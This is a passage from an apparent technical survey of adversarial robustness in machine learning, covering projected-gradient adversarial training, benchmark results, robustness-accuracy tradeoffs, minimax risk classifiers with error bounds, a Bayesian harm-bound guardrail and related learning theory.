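If an input has 1,000 coordinates with a weight of 0.01 each, and its margin is 2, then changing one coordinate by ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by only 0.0025, but changing all of them can lower it by 2.5. The margin then falls to −0.5 and the prediction flips. In logistic regression, the probability of the true label would drop from 88% to 38%.

Random changes of similar size barely affect this classifier. If the adversary drew each change at random between −0.25 and 0.25, most of them would cancel out, and the margin would typically move by about 0.05. A test with random noise would therefore find no fault.

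A learner can train a linear model against the adversary without searching for attacks, by using the worst-case margin in the loss instead of the ordinary margin. The learner then favours a few coordinates with strong evidence over many with weak evidence. For example, a single coordinate with a weight of 1 and a value of 2 gives a margin of 2, and an adversary that can change each input by at most 0.25 can reduce that margin only to 1.75.

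### Projected gradient training

Deep networks have no such formula, so the learner has to search for the worst input. Mądry and colleagues set out the method that most later work follows. On CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven attack steps of size 2.

For each training image, the algorithm starts from a random point within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether an increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value one step in the direction that raises the loss:

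x_new = Π( x_old + α × sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x_old; θ), y)) )

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which resets any value beyond the limit to the limit, so a colour value that was originally 100 stays between 92 and 108. After seven steps, the algorithm trains on the altered image by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and changing θ to lower the loss. It then alters the next batch of images by attacking the updated network.

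Changing θ also changes which alteration is the worst, so it isn't obvious that the second half of this procedure works. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that a small step that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the maximum. Neural networks with ReLUs violate the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds the worst input only approximately, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

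The inner search could also miss the worst input. To check, the researchers attacked several images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at inputs that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that there might be isolated inputs with a much higher loss that such attacks would not find.

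Two ways of saving computation failed. A one-step attack takes much less computation, but when ε was large, networks trained on it learned to handle only the alterations it produces and had no resistance to attacks with several steps. Small networks trained against the stronger attack gave every image the same label. Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

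### Robust accuracy since 2017

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version. On handwritten digits, where ε was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, their network scored 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Unlike many other defences of the period, adversarial training remained effective when other researchers designed better attacks.

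Most researchers now compare results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, one of which works without gradients. The choice of attack noticeably affects the score. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one network scored 48.4% against 100 steps of projected gradient ascent but 42.4% against AutoAttack. The figures below are for AutoAttack unless otherwise stated.

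Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry's network to 71% six years later (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*). In July 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard had reached 75.28% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). It uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that modifies a network after adversarial training. Just before each activation function, the method removes small variations of a feature around its average over the training set, so that a slight change to the image is less likely to reach later layers.

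On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a limit of 4/255, the top entry scored 62.12%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already reported 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, but the leaderboard that Bunzel surveyed, whose newest entries dated from 2024, did not include their model.

### More data and larger networks

Much of the improvement came from extra training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so the leading methods add millions of artificial photographs generated by diffusion models. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by training one network on different mixtures of original and generated images. With only the original images, it classified 77.2% of unaltered test images correctly and 56.9% under a 40-step gradient attack. When 90% of the training images came from a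 pool of 50 million generated ones, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. A larger network trained for 10,000 epochs, five times as long as their standard run, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack.

Wang, Li and colleagues scaled adversarial training furthest on ImageNet, using a model with a billion parameters and about a billion captioned images from the web. To limit computation, they trained in two stages. The first stage, which made up most of the training, used images 112 pixels wide and one-step attacks. The much shorter second stage used images 224 pixels wide and three-step attacks. In tests on a smaller network, the smaller images reduced computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under a 20-step attack only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled computation without any benefit. Skipping the second stage lowered robust accuracy to 39.3%.

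It is doubtful that this can continue. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results. The formula helped them use computation more efficiently. One of their networks beat the previous best by a point with the same training budget and less than a third as many parameters. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, scored 73.71%. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used.

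To find out why the curve levels off, they looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. By the team's criteria, 727 images no longer fitted their original label. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In others, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people could correctly label all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

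A limit of 8/255 is therefore sometimes large enough to change the right answer on these tiny photographs. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, which is still a gap of 17 percentage points. The estimate for people comes from only three members of the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them.

### Lower accuracy on unaltered inputs

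Mądry's network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the same architecture scored 95.2% after ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for nearly all of the 186 robust models on the leaderboard:

| Dataset and limit | Top robust model, unaltered images | Top robust model, attacked images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Average accuracy lost across all robust models |
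|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each robust model with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a similar architecture instead, which exaggerates the loss on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, that loss is 14.0 points.

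How much this matters depends on how often attacks occur. Even if the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model got every attacked image wrong, it would make fewer mistakes overall than the top robust model as long as attackers altered less than about 7% of the images. The share of attacked inputs could easily be higher for a spam filter or a malware detector, and is probably zero for a camera that sorts fruit. A simple count of mistakes is the wrong measure if a single successful attack could cause a disaster.

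### Changes outside the limit

Robustness to one kind of change does not ensure robustness to another. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply when the attack slightly exceeded the ε used in training. Other attacks limit the l2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. With an l2 limit of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an adversary can change one colour value by 127 steps out of 255, which a limit of 8 steps per value forbids. But it cannot change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps each, which the per-value limit allows, because the total distance would be about 1.7.

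Training against one kind of attack can give some protection against others. Wang, Li and colleagues trained only against l∞ attacks, yet their largest model beat earlier models trained this way by about 14 points under l2 attacks and about 13 points under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to a network's architecture, mainly in the layers that first process the image, also improved resistance to l1 and l2 attacks.

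Visible changes are harder to anticipate. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns. People still recognised more than 93% of the objects. Networks trained on such images coped with patterns in new shapes but not in new colours.

The same researchers tested 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against these patterns and other visible changes, such as blurring and unfamiliar art styles. Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4-point lower rate. The larger models had usually also been trained on more data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained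 on far more images.

### A robot that follows people

Accuracy on photographs may be a poor guide to how a machine behaves. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognised hand gestures on camera that switched the following on and off. A second turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movement commands. They tested each version of the two networks in seven scenarios, such as passing through a gate or driving along a narrow hallway.

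The researchers trained the gesture network with limits of 0, 1 and 2 steps per colour value, where 0 is ordinary training. Across the seven scenarios, the network misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures respectively. People can't see a change of two steps, so training for even very modest robustness made the robot unreliable. The method may be partly responsible, because the researchers used a single-step attack and retrained only the last few layers, while Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training needs a network with considerable capacity.

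For the movement network, a safety rule replaced the small neighbourhood around each example. The rule was that the robot must not drive forward when something is less than 20 centimetres ahead. Certified training enforced the rule by minimising a proven upper limit on the loss instead of searching for attacks. Stricter versions of the rule covered more combinations of laser readings.

| Training | Accuracy on held-out readings | Scenarios completed |
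|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Mildest rule | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Stricter rule | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Strictest rule | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network with ordinary training drove best, but the researchers found laser readings that made it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. The other networks were immune to such attacks. With the two milder rules, the robot failed only while moving forward, near the edge of the situations that the rule covered. It had apparently become too reluctant to drive forward where it was safe. The test used one robot and seven scenarios, so the exact counts mean little, but performance fell with each stricter rule.

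A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested newer training methods on autonomous driving, indoor navigation and gesture recognition. These methods somewhat reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy, but it was still about ten times as large as the gain in robustness.

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

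Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however good the training. In an example of the kind they analysed, the label is either −1 or 1, and one strong feature equals the label 90% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, but with an average of 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other. Averaging all the weak features cancels most of the noise and predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time.

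An adversary with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label, and the same classifier is then right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. No classifier can do better than 90% under attack, because the adversary can also remove all the information from the weak features. Robustness therefore requires losing almost ten points of ordinary accuracy, even with more data.

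Tianyu Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the conflict comes from how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires the model to keep the original label everywhere within ε, even where the evidence has changed. In the first section's number-line example, this definition gave even a perfect classifier an adversarial risk of 10%. In Tsipras's example, someone who could see all 10,001 features of an altered input would reasonably conclude that it belongs to the other class.

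The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which label an altered input should have. With photographs, people usually see no difference, so they would keep the original label. The 727 images that no longer fitted their labels are exceptions. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce such images too, and a network that learns from them learns some wrong answers.

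Experiments suggest that much of the accuracy loss seen so far is avoidable. In the study by Wu and colleagues, generated images raised ordinary and robust accuracy by 17 points each. Their network's accuracy also depended on β, a setting in a method by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss when predictions on the original and altered image disagree, and β is the penalty's weight. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% on unaltered images and from 71.3% to 70.7% on attacked ones, although it was supposed to improve robustness while reducing ordinary accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) reports that mild adversarial training, which changed each colour value by at most half a step, made transformers more accurate on unaltered ImageNet images but made convolutional networks, an older design, less accurate.

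However, nearly all the robust models in Bunzel's survey did worse than their ordinary counterparts, and none did better by more than 0.4 points. Tsipras's example proves that some loss can be unavoidable, but nobody knows how much is unavoidable for real photographs. More data and better settings keep reducing the measured loss, so today's figures probably overstate the unavoidable part.

### Correct on most nearby inputs

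Part of the difficulty is that a model fails the adversarial test if even one point within the limit fools it. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes a less demanding standard called probabilistic robustness, which balances average and worst-case performance. It requires the model to be right on most nearby inputs instead of all of them. The modeller chooses a distribution of changes, for example uniform within ε, and a tolerated share of failures τ. For each case, the loss that counts is the lowest number t that satisfies

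P( ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) > t ) ≤ τ

where δ is a random change. If τ is 1%, the learner ignores the worst 1% of nearby inputs and minimises the highest loss among the rest. As τ approaches zero, the standard approaches the adversarial one.

The linear classifier with 1,000 small weights fails the adversarial test, because the worst change within ε = 0.25 reduces its margin from 2 to −0.5. But uniform random changes move the margin by only about 0.05, and flipping the prediction would take a shift more than 40 times as large. The classifier therefore passes the probabilistic test for any tolerance that matters in practice, so training to pass that test would not make the learner give up its many weak features.

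The threshold t is hard to minimise directly, so a practical alternative is to minimise the average loss over the worst share τ of the changes, which is never lower than t. With τ = 10%, the learner could draw 20 random changes for each image, average the two highest losses and adjust θ to reduce that average. With τ = 100%, this is the same as training with random noise.

Testing is also simple. If 300 random changes to an input cause no mistakes, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would. This holds only for the distribution the changes were drawn from, and uniform noise may be a poor model of a dirty lens or a faulty sensor. The test also offers little protection against an attacker, who can follow the gradient to rare inputs that 300 random draws would almost certainly miss.

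## Error bounds that can be proved before deployment

Minimising adversarial risk produces a number as well as a model: the highest expected loss that the adversary can cause. This number is an upper limit on the model's true expected loss, provided that the true distribution P belongs to the uncertainty set U. The proof takes one line. If P is in U, it is one of the distributions the adversary could have chosen, so

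E_P[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] ≤ max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

The bound does not depend on how complicated the model is. It allows any function but requires a limited set of distributions, U, whereas Vapnik's bound for ERM requires a limited set of functions. The hard part is making U large enough to contain P but small enough for the bound to be useful.

Some common uncertainty sets cannot contain P even when conditions stay the same. In the label game, every distribution in the set gives zero probability to inputs outside the training data. A car's next photograph will almost certainly differ from all its training photographs, so P is not in the set, and the value of the game bounds only the error on the training inputs. Sets that reweight the training cases have the same problem. Wasserstein sets can contain P because their adversary moves inputs, but guarantees that rely on P being in the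 set have an error term that shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error term takes 1,024 times as many examples. Sinha and colleagues obtained a faster rate by limiting the richness of the model class instead.

### Minimax risk classifiers

Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, built a set that can contain P. It includes every distribution of inputs and labels whose feature averages are close to the training averages τ:

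U = { Q : |E_Q[φ_i(x, y)] − τ_i| ≤ λ_i for every feature i }

The adversary may now choose the inputs as well as the labels, including inputs that nobody has seen. P belongs to U if the true average of each feature i lies within λ_i of its training average. This reduces a condition on an unknown distribution over all possible photographs to one on a finite list of averages, which statisticians know how to check. A minimax risk classifier is the rule with the lowest worst-case error rate over the distributions in U.

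Because the adversary has more freedom here, the modeller needs more features. In the earlier example, 45 of 50 "prize" emails and 10 of 50 others were spam, and two features, one for spam and one for spam containing "prize", reduced the label game's worst-case error to 15%. Here the adversary could match both averages and still put "prize" into every legitimate email, raising the worst-case error to 45%. Adding the same two features for legitimate emails brings it back to 15% if the averages are exact.

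Training minimises

1 − Σ τ_i θ_i + Σ λ_i |θ_i| + M(θ)

M(θ) = max over inputs x and non-empty sets S of labels { (Σ_{j in S} θ·φ(x, j) − 1) / |S| }

The zero-one label game minimises almost the same expression, but averages the maximum over the training inputs instead of taking the largest value over all inputs. The minimum found in training is the upper bound on the error rate, so the bound requires no extra computation. A second optimisation gives a lower bound by finding the most favourable distribution in U. Searching all possible inputs is usually impractical, so the implementations search only the training inputs. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, prove that the error this introduces shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√n.

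### How wide the intervals must be

For a feature with values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n independent examples misses the true average by more than w with probability at most 2exp(−2nw²). With m features, the chance that any of them misses by more than w is at most m times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ gives

w = √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With 100 features, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, w is 0.020. For one feature alone, w would be 0.014, so covering all 100 at once adds less than 0.01. Even with 100,000 features, w would be only 0.028. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart's experiments on covariate shift used separate intervals, but by this formula, modestly wider intervals would have covered all their features together.

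Suppose the spam filter learns from 10,000 emails in the same proportions as before. With four features, w is 0.016. The adversary can raise legitimate emails containing "prize" from 5% to 6.6% of all emails, and spam without it from 10% to 13.2%. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore 19.8%, and the same calculation in the other direction gives a lower bound of 10.2%. With 100 emails, w would be ten times as large.

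The formula requires the modeller to choose the features before looking at the training data. If an algorithm selects them using the same data, it tends to pick features whose training averages are misleading, so the intervals must be wider. The extra width depends on how many candidates the algorithm could have selected.

### How close the bounds came

In 2020, Mazuelas and colleagues compared the bounds with error rates from cross-validation on six public datasets:

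| Dataset | Lower bound | Measured error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| Haberman | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| Indian liver | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| Diabetes | 22% | 26% | 28% |
| Credit | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Glass | 22% | 36% | 47% |

The upper bound was within three percentage points of the measured error on all but the glass data. But the researchers used intervals about eight times narrower than the formula requires for 95% confidence, so the bounds are not guaranteed at that level.

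The later experiments by Mazuelas and colleagues have the same limitation. On ten datasets, the upper bound typically differed from the error rate by about five percentage points. It was closer than bounds from PAC-Bayes, an older way of deriving guarantees for randomised predictors. But the default interval extended only 0.3 standard errors on each side, and a sample average falls that close to its true value only about 24% of the time. Because the classifiers used 1,000 random features for each label, P was almost certainly outside U.

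The bounds stayed useful because a missed average does only limited damage. If e_i is the actual error in the average of feature i, then

true error rate ≤ upper bound + Σ (e_i − λ_i) |θ_i|

Suppose ten features have parameters of size 0.2, the rest have parameters of zero, and each of the ten averages misses its interval by 0.005. The true error rate can then exceed the bound by at most one percentage point. Features with a parameter of zero add nothing to this excess, however far their averages miss their intervals.

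Narrow intervals also make better classifiers. The term Σ λ_i|θ_i| is again the lasso penalty, and intervals wide enough for every possible distribution would make this penalty suppress useful features. A modeller who wants both accuracy and a guarantee can train with narrow intervals and then replace e_i in the formula above with the width that gives 95% confidence. If the narrow intervals were 0.003 and the wide ones 0.020, this would add 3.4 percentage points to the bound in the ten-feature example. On two larger datasets, the researchers found that bounds at this confidence level were still informative.

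The bound can also replace cross-validation for choosing settings. Cross-validation usually trains a model ten times for each candidate setting, while the bound requires one training run. On the ten datasets, a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation averaged a 17.1% error rate. A minimax risk classifier tuned by its own bound averaged 19.7% when it chose labels at random according to its probabilities, and 17.4% when it always chose the most probable label. The second version is more accurate in practice but has a weaker guarantee, because its error rate has only been proved to be at most twice that of the first.

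### Large datasets, wrong labels and deep networks

Minimax risk classifiers were slow to train at first. ERM can update a model from a few examples at a time because its objective is an average, but M(θ) is a maximum, which a small sample may miss. Written as a linear program, the training problem has one constraint for each training input and each non-empty set of labels, so ten classes give 1,023 constraints per input.

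Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, start with a few constraints, solve the small problem, add the constraints that the solution violates most, and repeat. When there are many features, they add those gradually too. On handwritten digits, training took about 42 minutes, compared with 50 hours for the earlier method. On CIFAR-100 it took 27 hours, and the earlier method could not finish. Stopping early leaves out constraints, which makes the adversary look weaker than it is, so the reported bound can be too low. When all features are included, it is too low by at most the largest remaining violation, which the researchers allowed to reach 0.01.

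*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) adapts this approach to boosting, which builds an accurate classifier from many simple rules. The method requires the adversary to keep each rule's average agreement with the labels within λ of its value in the training data. If a share p of the training labels is wrong, each average moves by at most 2p, so a modeller can account for the errors by widening the intervals. With 10% of labels wrong, the extra width would be as much as 0.2, a large increase needed to protect against every possible pattern of errors.

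The experiments used much narrower intervals, of 1/√n. On eight datasets with clean labels, the average error rate was 17.9%, compared with 18.3% for AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method. With 10% of the training labels flipped at random, the figures were 19.7% and 22.3%. The minimax value was close to the measured error, but with clean labels it was one or two percentage points below that error on three of the eight datasets, so it was not a reliable guarantee.

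Bondugula and colleagues train deep networks with a family of losses that ranges from zero-one loss to log loss. Each loss is at least as large as the zero-one loss, so its worst-case value also bounds the error rate. At the default setting, the loss can exceed the zero-one loss by as much as 0.4, so the bound may be very loose. It is also doubtful that the true distribution lies in the uncertainty set, because the network learns its features from the training data and the researchers chose very narrow intervals to improve performance. Their main experiments report accuracy and calibration but do not test the bound.

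### Two futures that fit the same data

All these intervals describe the distribution that produced the training data. If spammers removed "prize" from half of their messages that contain it, spam containing "prize" would fall from 45% to 22.5% of all emails, far outside an interval of ±1.6 points. The filter's error rate would rise to 37.5%, almost twice its upper bound.

More data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Suppose that a detector's training images all show daylight, but 10% of future images will show night, and every night image will contain a certain dark shape. In one world the shape is always a pedestrian, and in another it is always a shadow. However many daytime images there are, the training data are identical in both worlds, so a learner must make the same predictions in both. If it answers "pedestrian" with probability q, its error rate at night is 1 − q in the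 first world and q in the second. One of these is at least 50%, so in one of the worlds its overall error rate is at least 5 percentage points higher than if it knew the night-time rule.

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, uses such a pair of worlds to derive a lower limit on error for systems that switch between a calm and a crisis regime. The limit is proportional to the chance of a switch and to how differently the available models can treat the two regimes. It weakens once the training data include some crisis examples. If both regimes appear in training and only their shares change, the increase in error has an exact formula:

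future risk − training risk = (future crisis share − training crisis share) × (crisis risk − calm risk)

Model A from the first section has error rates of 5% by day and 60% at night, so raising the share of night images from 5% to 15% increases its average error rate by 0.10 × 0.55, or 5.5 percentage points.

The formula is hard to apply before deployment, though easy afterwards. Poudel tested a penalty based on it with 25 years of data on global share indices. When the calculation used the actual share of crisis periods in the later data, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the observed increases in error. When it used only the training data, there was no significant correlation, because a model could recognise a crisis but not predict when one would come.

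A minimax learner cannot avoid the extra error in the two-worlds argument, but its bound can account for it. If U contains both worlds, the best strategy at night is a 50–50 guess, and the worst-case value includes the extra 5%. Under log loss, the entropy bound for covariate shift also accounts for this kind of error, by treating inputs that the source never covers as coin tosses. If U leaves out one of the worlds, the bound may be lower but fail to hold in that world.

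### Caution over hypotheses that remain plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to the actions of an AI system. The aim is to calculate an upper limit on the chance of harm before each action, so that a guardrail can block the action if that limit is above some threshold. The uncertainty is about which theory of the world is correct.

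They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote may ignore that member, but the highest chance of harm that any member predicts cannot be below the true one. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, and giving the least plausible one a veto would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight caution by plausibility. They pick the theory that maximises

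(probability of the theory given the data) × (chance of harm according to the theory)

and use that theory's chance of harm as the limit. An example with three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.030 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 0.020 |

The method picks theory B and sets the limit at 10%, while averaging over the theories would give 5.6%. The limit holds if A or B is true but fails if C is true, because the data do not yet favour C enough.

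Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent examples from one distribution, their bound on harm holds once there is enough data. The true theory is then the most probable one, so any theory with a higher product of probability and predicted harm must predict more harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed. For data that are not independent, their bounds hold only with some probability, and greater confidence generally means a looser bound.

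This method also requires the true theory to be on the list and have a prior probability above zero. The theorem for independent data further assumes that any two theories predict different observations, which excludes the two-worlds case. Suppose two theories predict the same daytime observations. The first has a probability of 90% and implies a 10% chance of harm from a night-time action, while the second has a probability of 10% and implies a 50% chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of harm gives 0.09 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the limit is the first theory's 10%. If the second theory is true, that limit is too low, and daytime data will never correct it. Bengio and colleagues list further open problems, including how to represent harm and how to estimate the probabilities accurately enough for a large system.

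### How many examples robustness requires

When the adversary changes individual inputs by up to ε but the population they are drawn from stays the same, more training data should help. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a learner can need far more data for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy.

In an example of the kind they analysed, each input has 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate averages 1 for one label and −1 for the other, in a direction the learner does not know, and has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner reverses the signs of all examples with the second label, averages the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Its approximate error rates are:

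| Training examples | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | 53% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 71% |
| 16 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

A classifier trained on a single example has weights that are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the 10,000 coordinates of an ordinary input, but an adversary can push every coordinate in whichever direction its noisy weight makes harmful. Training on more examples reduces the noise and leaves the adversary less to exploit.

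Schmidt and colleagues proved that in their model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but for robust accuracy the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to ε²√d, whatever the algorithm, where d is the number of coordinates. This helps explain why millions of generated images improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 so much. The number of extra examples needed depends on the kind of data, however. In a second model, every coordinate is either −1 or 1, and one example is enough for robust accuracy too, because a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1. Handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, resemble this second model more than colour photographs do.

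Most of the extra examples do not need labels. Yair Carmon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in Schmidt's first model, a learner can train an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label many more, and learn a robust classifier from those.

### When the learner must look outside the class

Vapnik's guarantee for ERM covers any set of functions that is not too rich. The usual measure of richness for two labels is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this guarantee fails for robust learning if the learner must choose a function from the set.

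A small version of their construction uses 300 photographs, all of pedestrians. Each rule in the set answers "pedestrian" for almost every image, but it gets one slightly altered version of each of 100 photographs wrong. There is a rule for every choice of 100 photographs, and no two rules get the same image wrong. The set is therefore very simple, with a VC dimension of 1.

Suppose only 200 of the photographs ever occur in use. One rule is then perfectly robust, because all its flaws belong to the 100 that never occur. A learner that has seen 100 of the photographs in use can avoid rules with flaws on those, but it cannot tell which of the remaining 200 occur. On average, half of its chosen rule's flaws will belong to photographs that occur, so an adversary can fool the rule on 50 of the 200 in use, or 25%. For any given number of examples, a larger version of the construction makes the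 learner fail in the same way.

The remedy is to let three rules vote. No two of them fail on the same image, so the majority is always right, although the voting rule is not itself in the set. Montasser and colleagues proved that any set of rules with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever changes the adversary is allowed to make, if the learner may output such a vote. The number of examples in their guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and their algorithm has to find rules that are robust on the training examples, which may be hard. The result shows that robust learning is possible but does not give a practical training method.

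### Surrogate losses that fail under attack

Adversarial training usually minimises a convex surrogate such as log loss, which is Fisher consistent when there is no adversary. Laurent Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is Fisher consistent for every distribution once an adversary can move the inputs.

Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 0.1, the adversary can move each by up to 0.1, and both labels are equally likely at every input. Always answering "positive" gives an error rate of 50%, which is the best possible under attack. Now suppose a classifier's score is 0.01 everywhere except at 0.05, where it is −0.01. The adversary can move any positive case to 0.05 and any negative case away from it, so the classifier is wrong every time. Yet its adversarial log loss is 0.698, barely above the lowest possible value of 0.693. Scores even closer to zero bring the loss arbitrarily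 close to the minimum, while the error rate stays at 100%.

Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed (2023) found the exact condition for two labels in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Write φ(s) for the loss when the score in favour of the true label is s. The loss is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if some score s satisfies

(φ(s) + φ(−s)) / 2 < φ(0)

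or, in words, if a firm guess on an evenly split case costs less on average than a score of zero. For a convex loss, the left-hand side is never below the right. A loss that falls from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at a score of 1, and stays flat on both sides, meets the condition, since a firm guess costs 0.5 and a score of zero costs 1. Such a loss is harder to optimise because a badly misclassified example has a gradient of zero.

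In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2025), Frank proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the distribution, the usual convex losses remain consistent exactly when the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. In the example above, "always positive" and "always negative" tie for best. If 60% of the labels were positive, "always positive" would be the only best answer, and minimising log loss would give a positive score of about 0.41 everywhere.

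Ties also arise when two equally common classes follow bell curves of the same width whose centres are less than 2ε apart. Any single threshold between them then does worse under attack than giving every input the same label. The problem therefore matters most when ε is large compared with the distance between the classes. Convex losses probably avoid it when ε is small and the classes are well separated. The theorems assume unlimited data and arbitrarily flexible models, so they do not predict how often a particular network will fail.

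### Estimating adversarial risk from the training data

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* offers a way to assess how vulnerable a trained model is without setting aside test data. It applies to support vector regression, which predicts a range for a numerical quantity, and to other methods that solve a similar kind of optimisation problem. A prediction fails if the adversary can move the case, within a stated region, to a point where the true value lies outside the predicted range.

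The method counts the training examples that either helped to determine the model or would fail under attack. The other examples had no influence on the model, so their success is evidence about new cases, much like success on test examples. If the count is 30 out of 1,000, the method gives an upper limit on the adversarial risk somewhat above 3%, and the margin shrinks as the training set grows. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence for any distribution, as long as the training examples and future cases are drawn independently from that distribution before the adversary acts. A designer can repeat the count for larger regions or other kinds of attack without retraining the model.

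To compute the count, we must know exactly, for each training example, whether any permitted change causes a failure. The earlier worst-case formula tells us this for a linear model. For a deep network, we can search for failures with an attack, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

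## Certificates that small changes cannot alter a prediction

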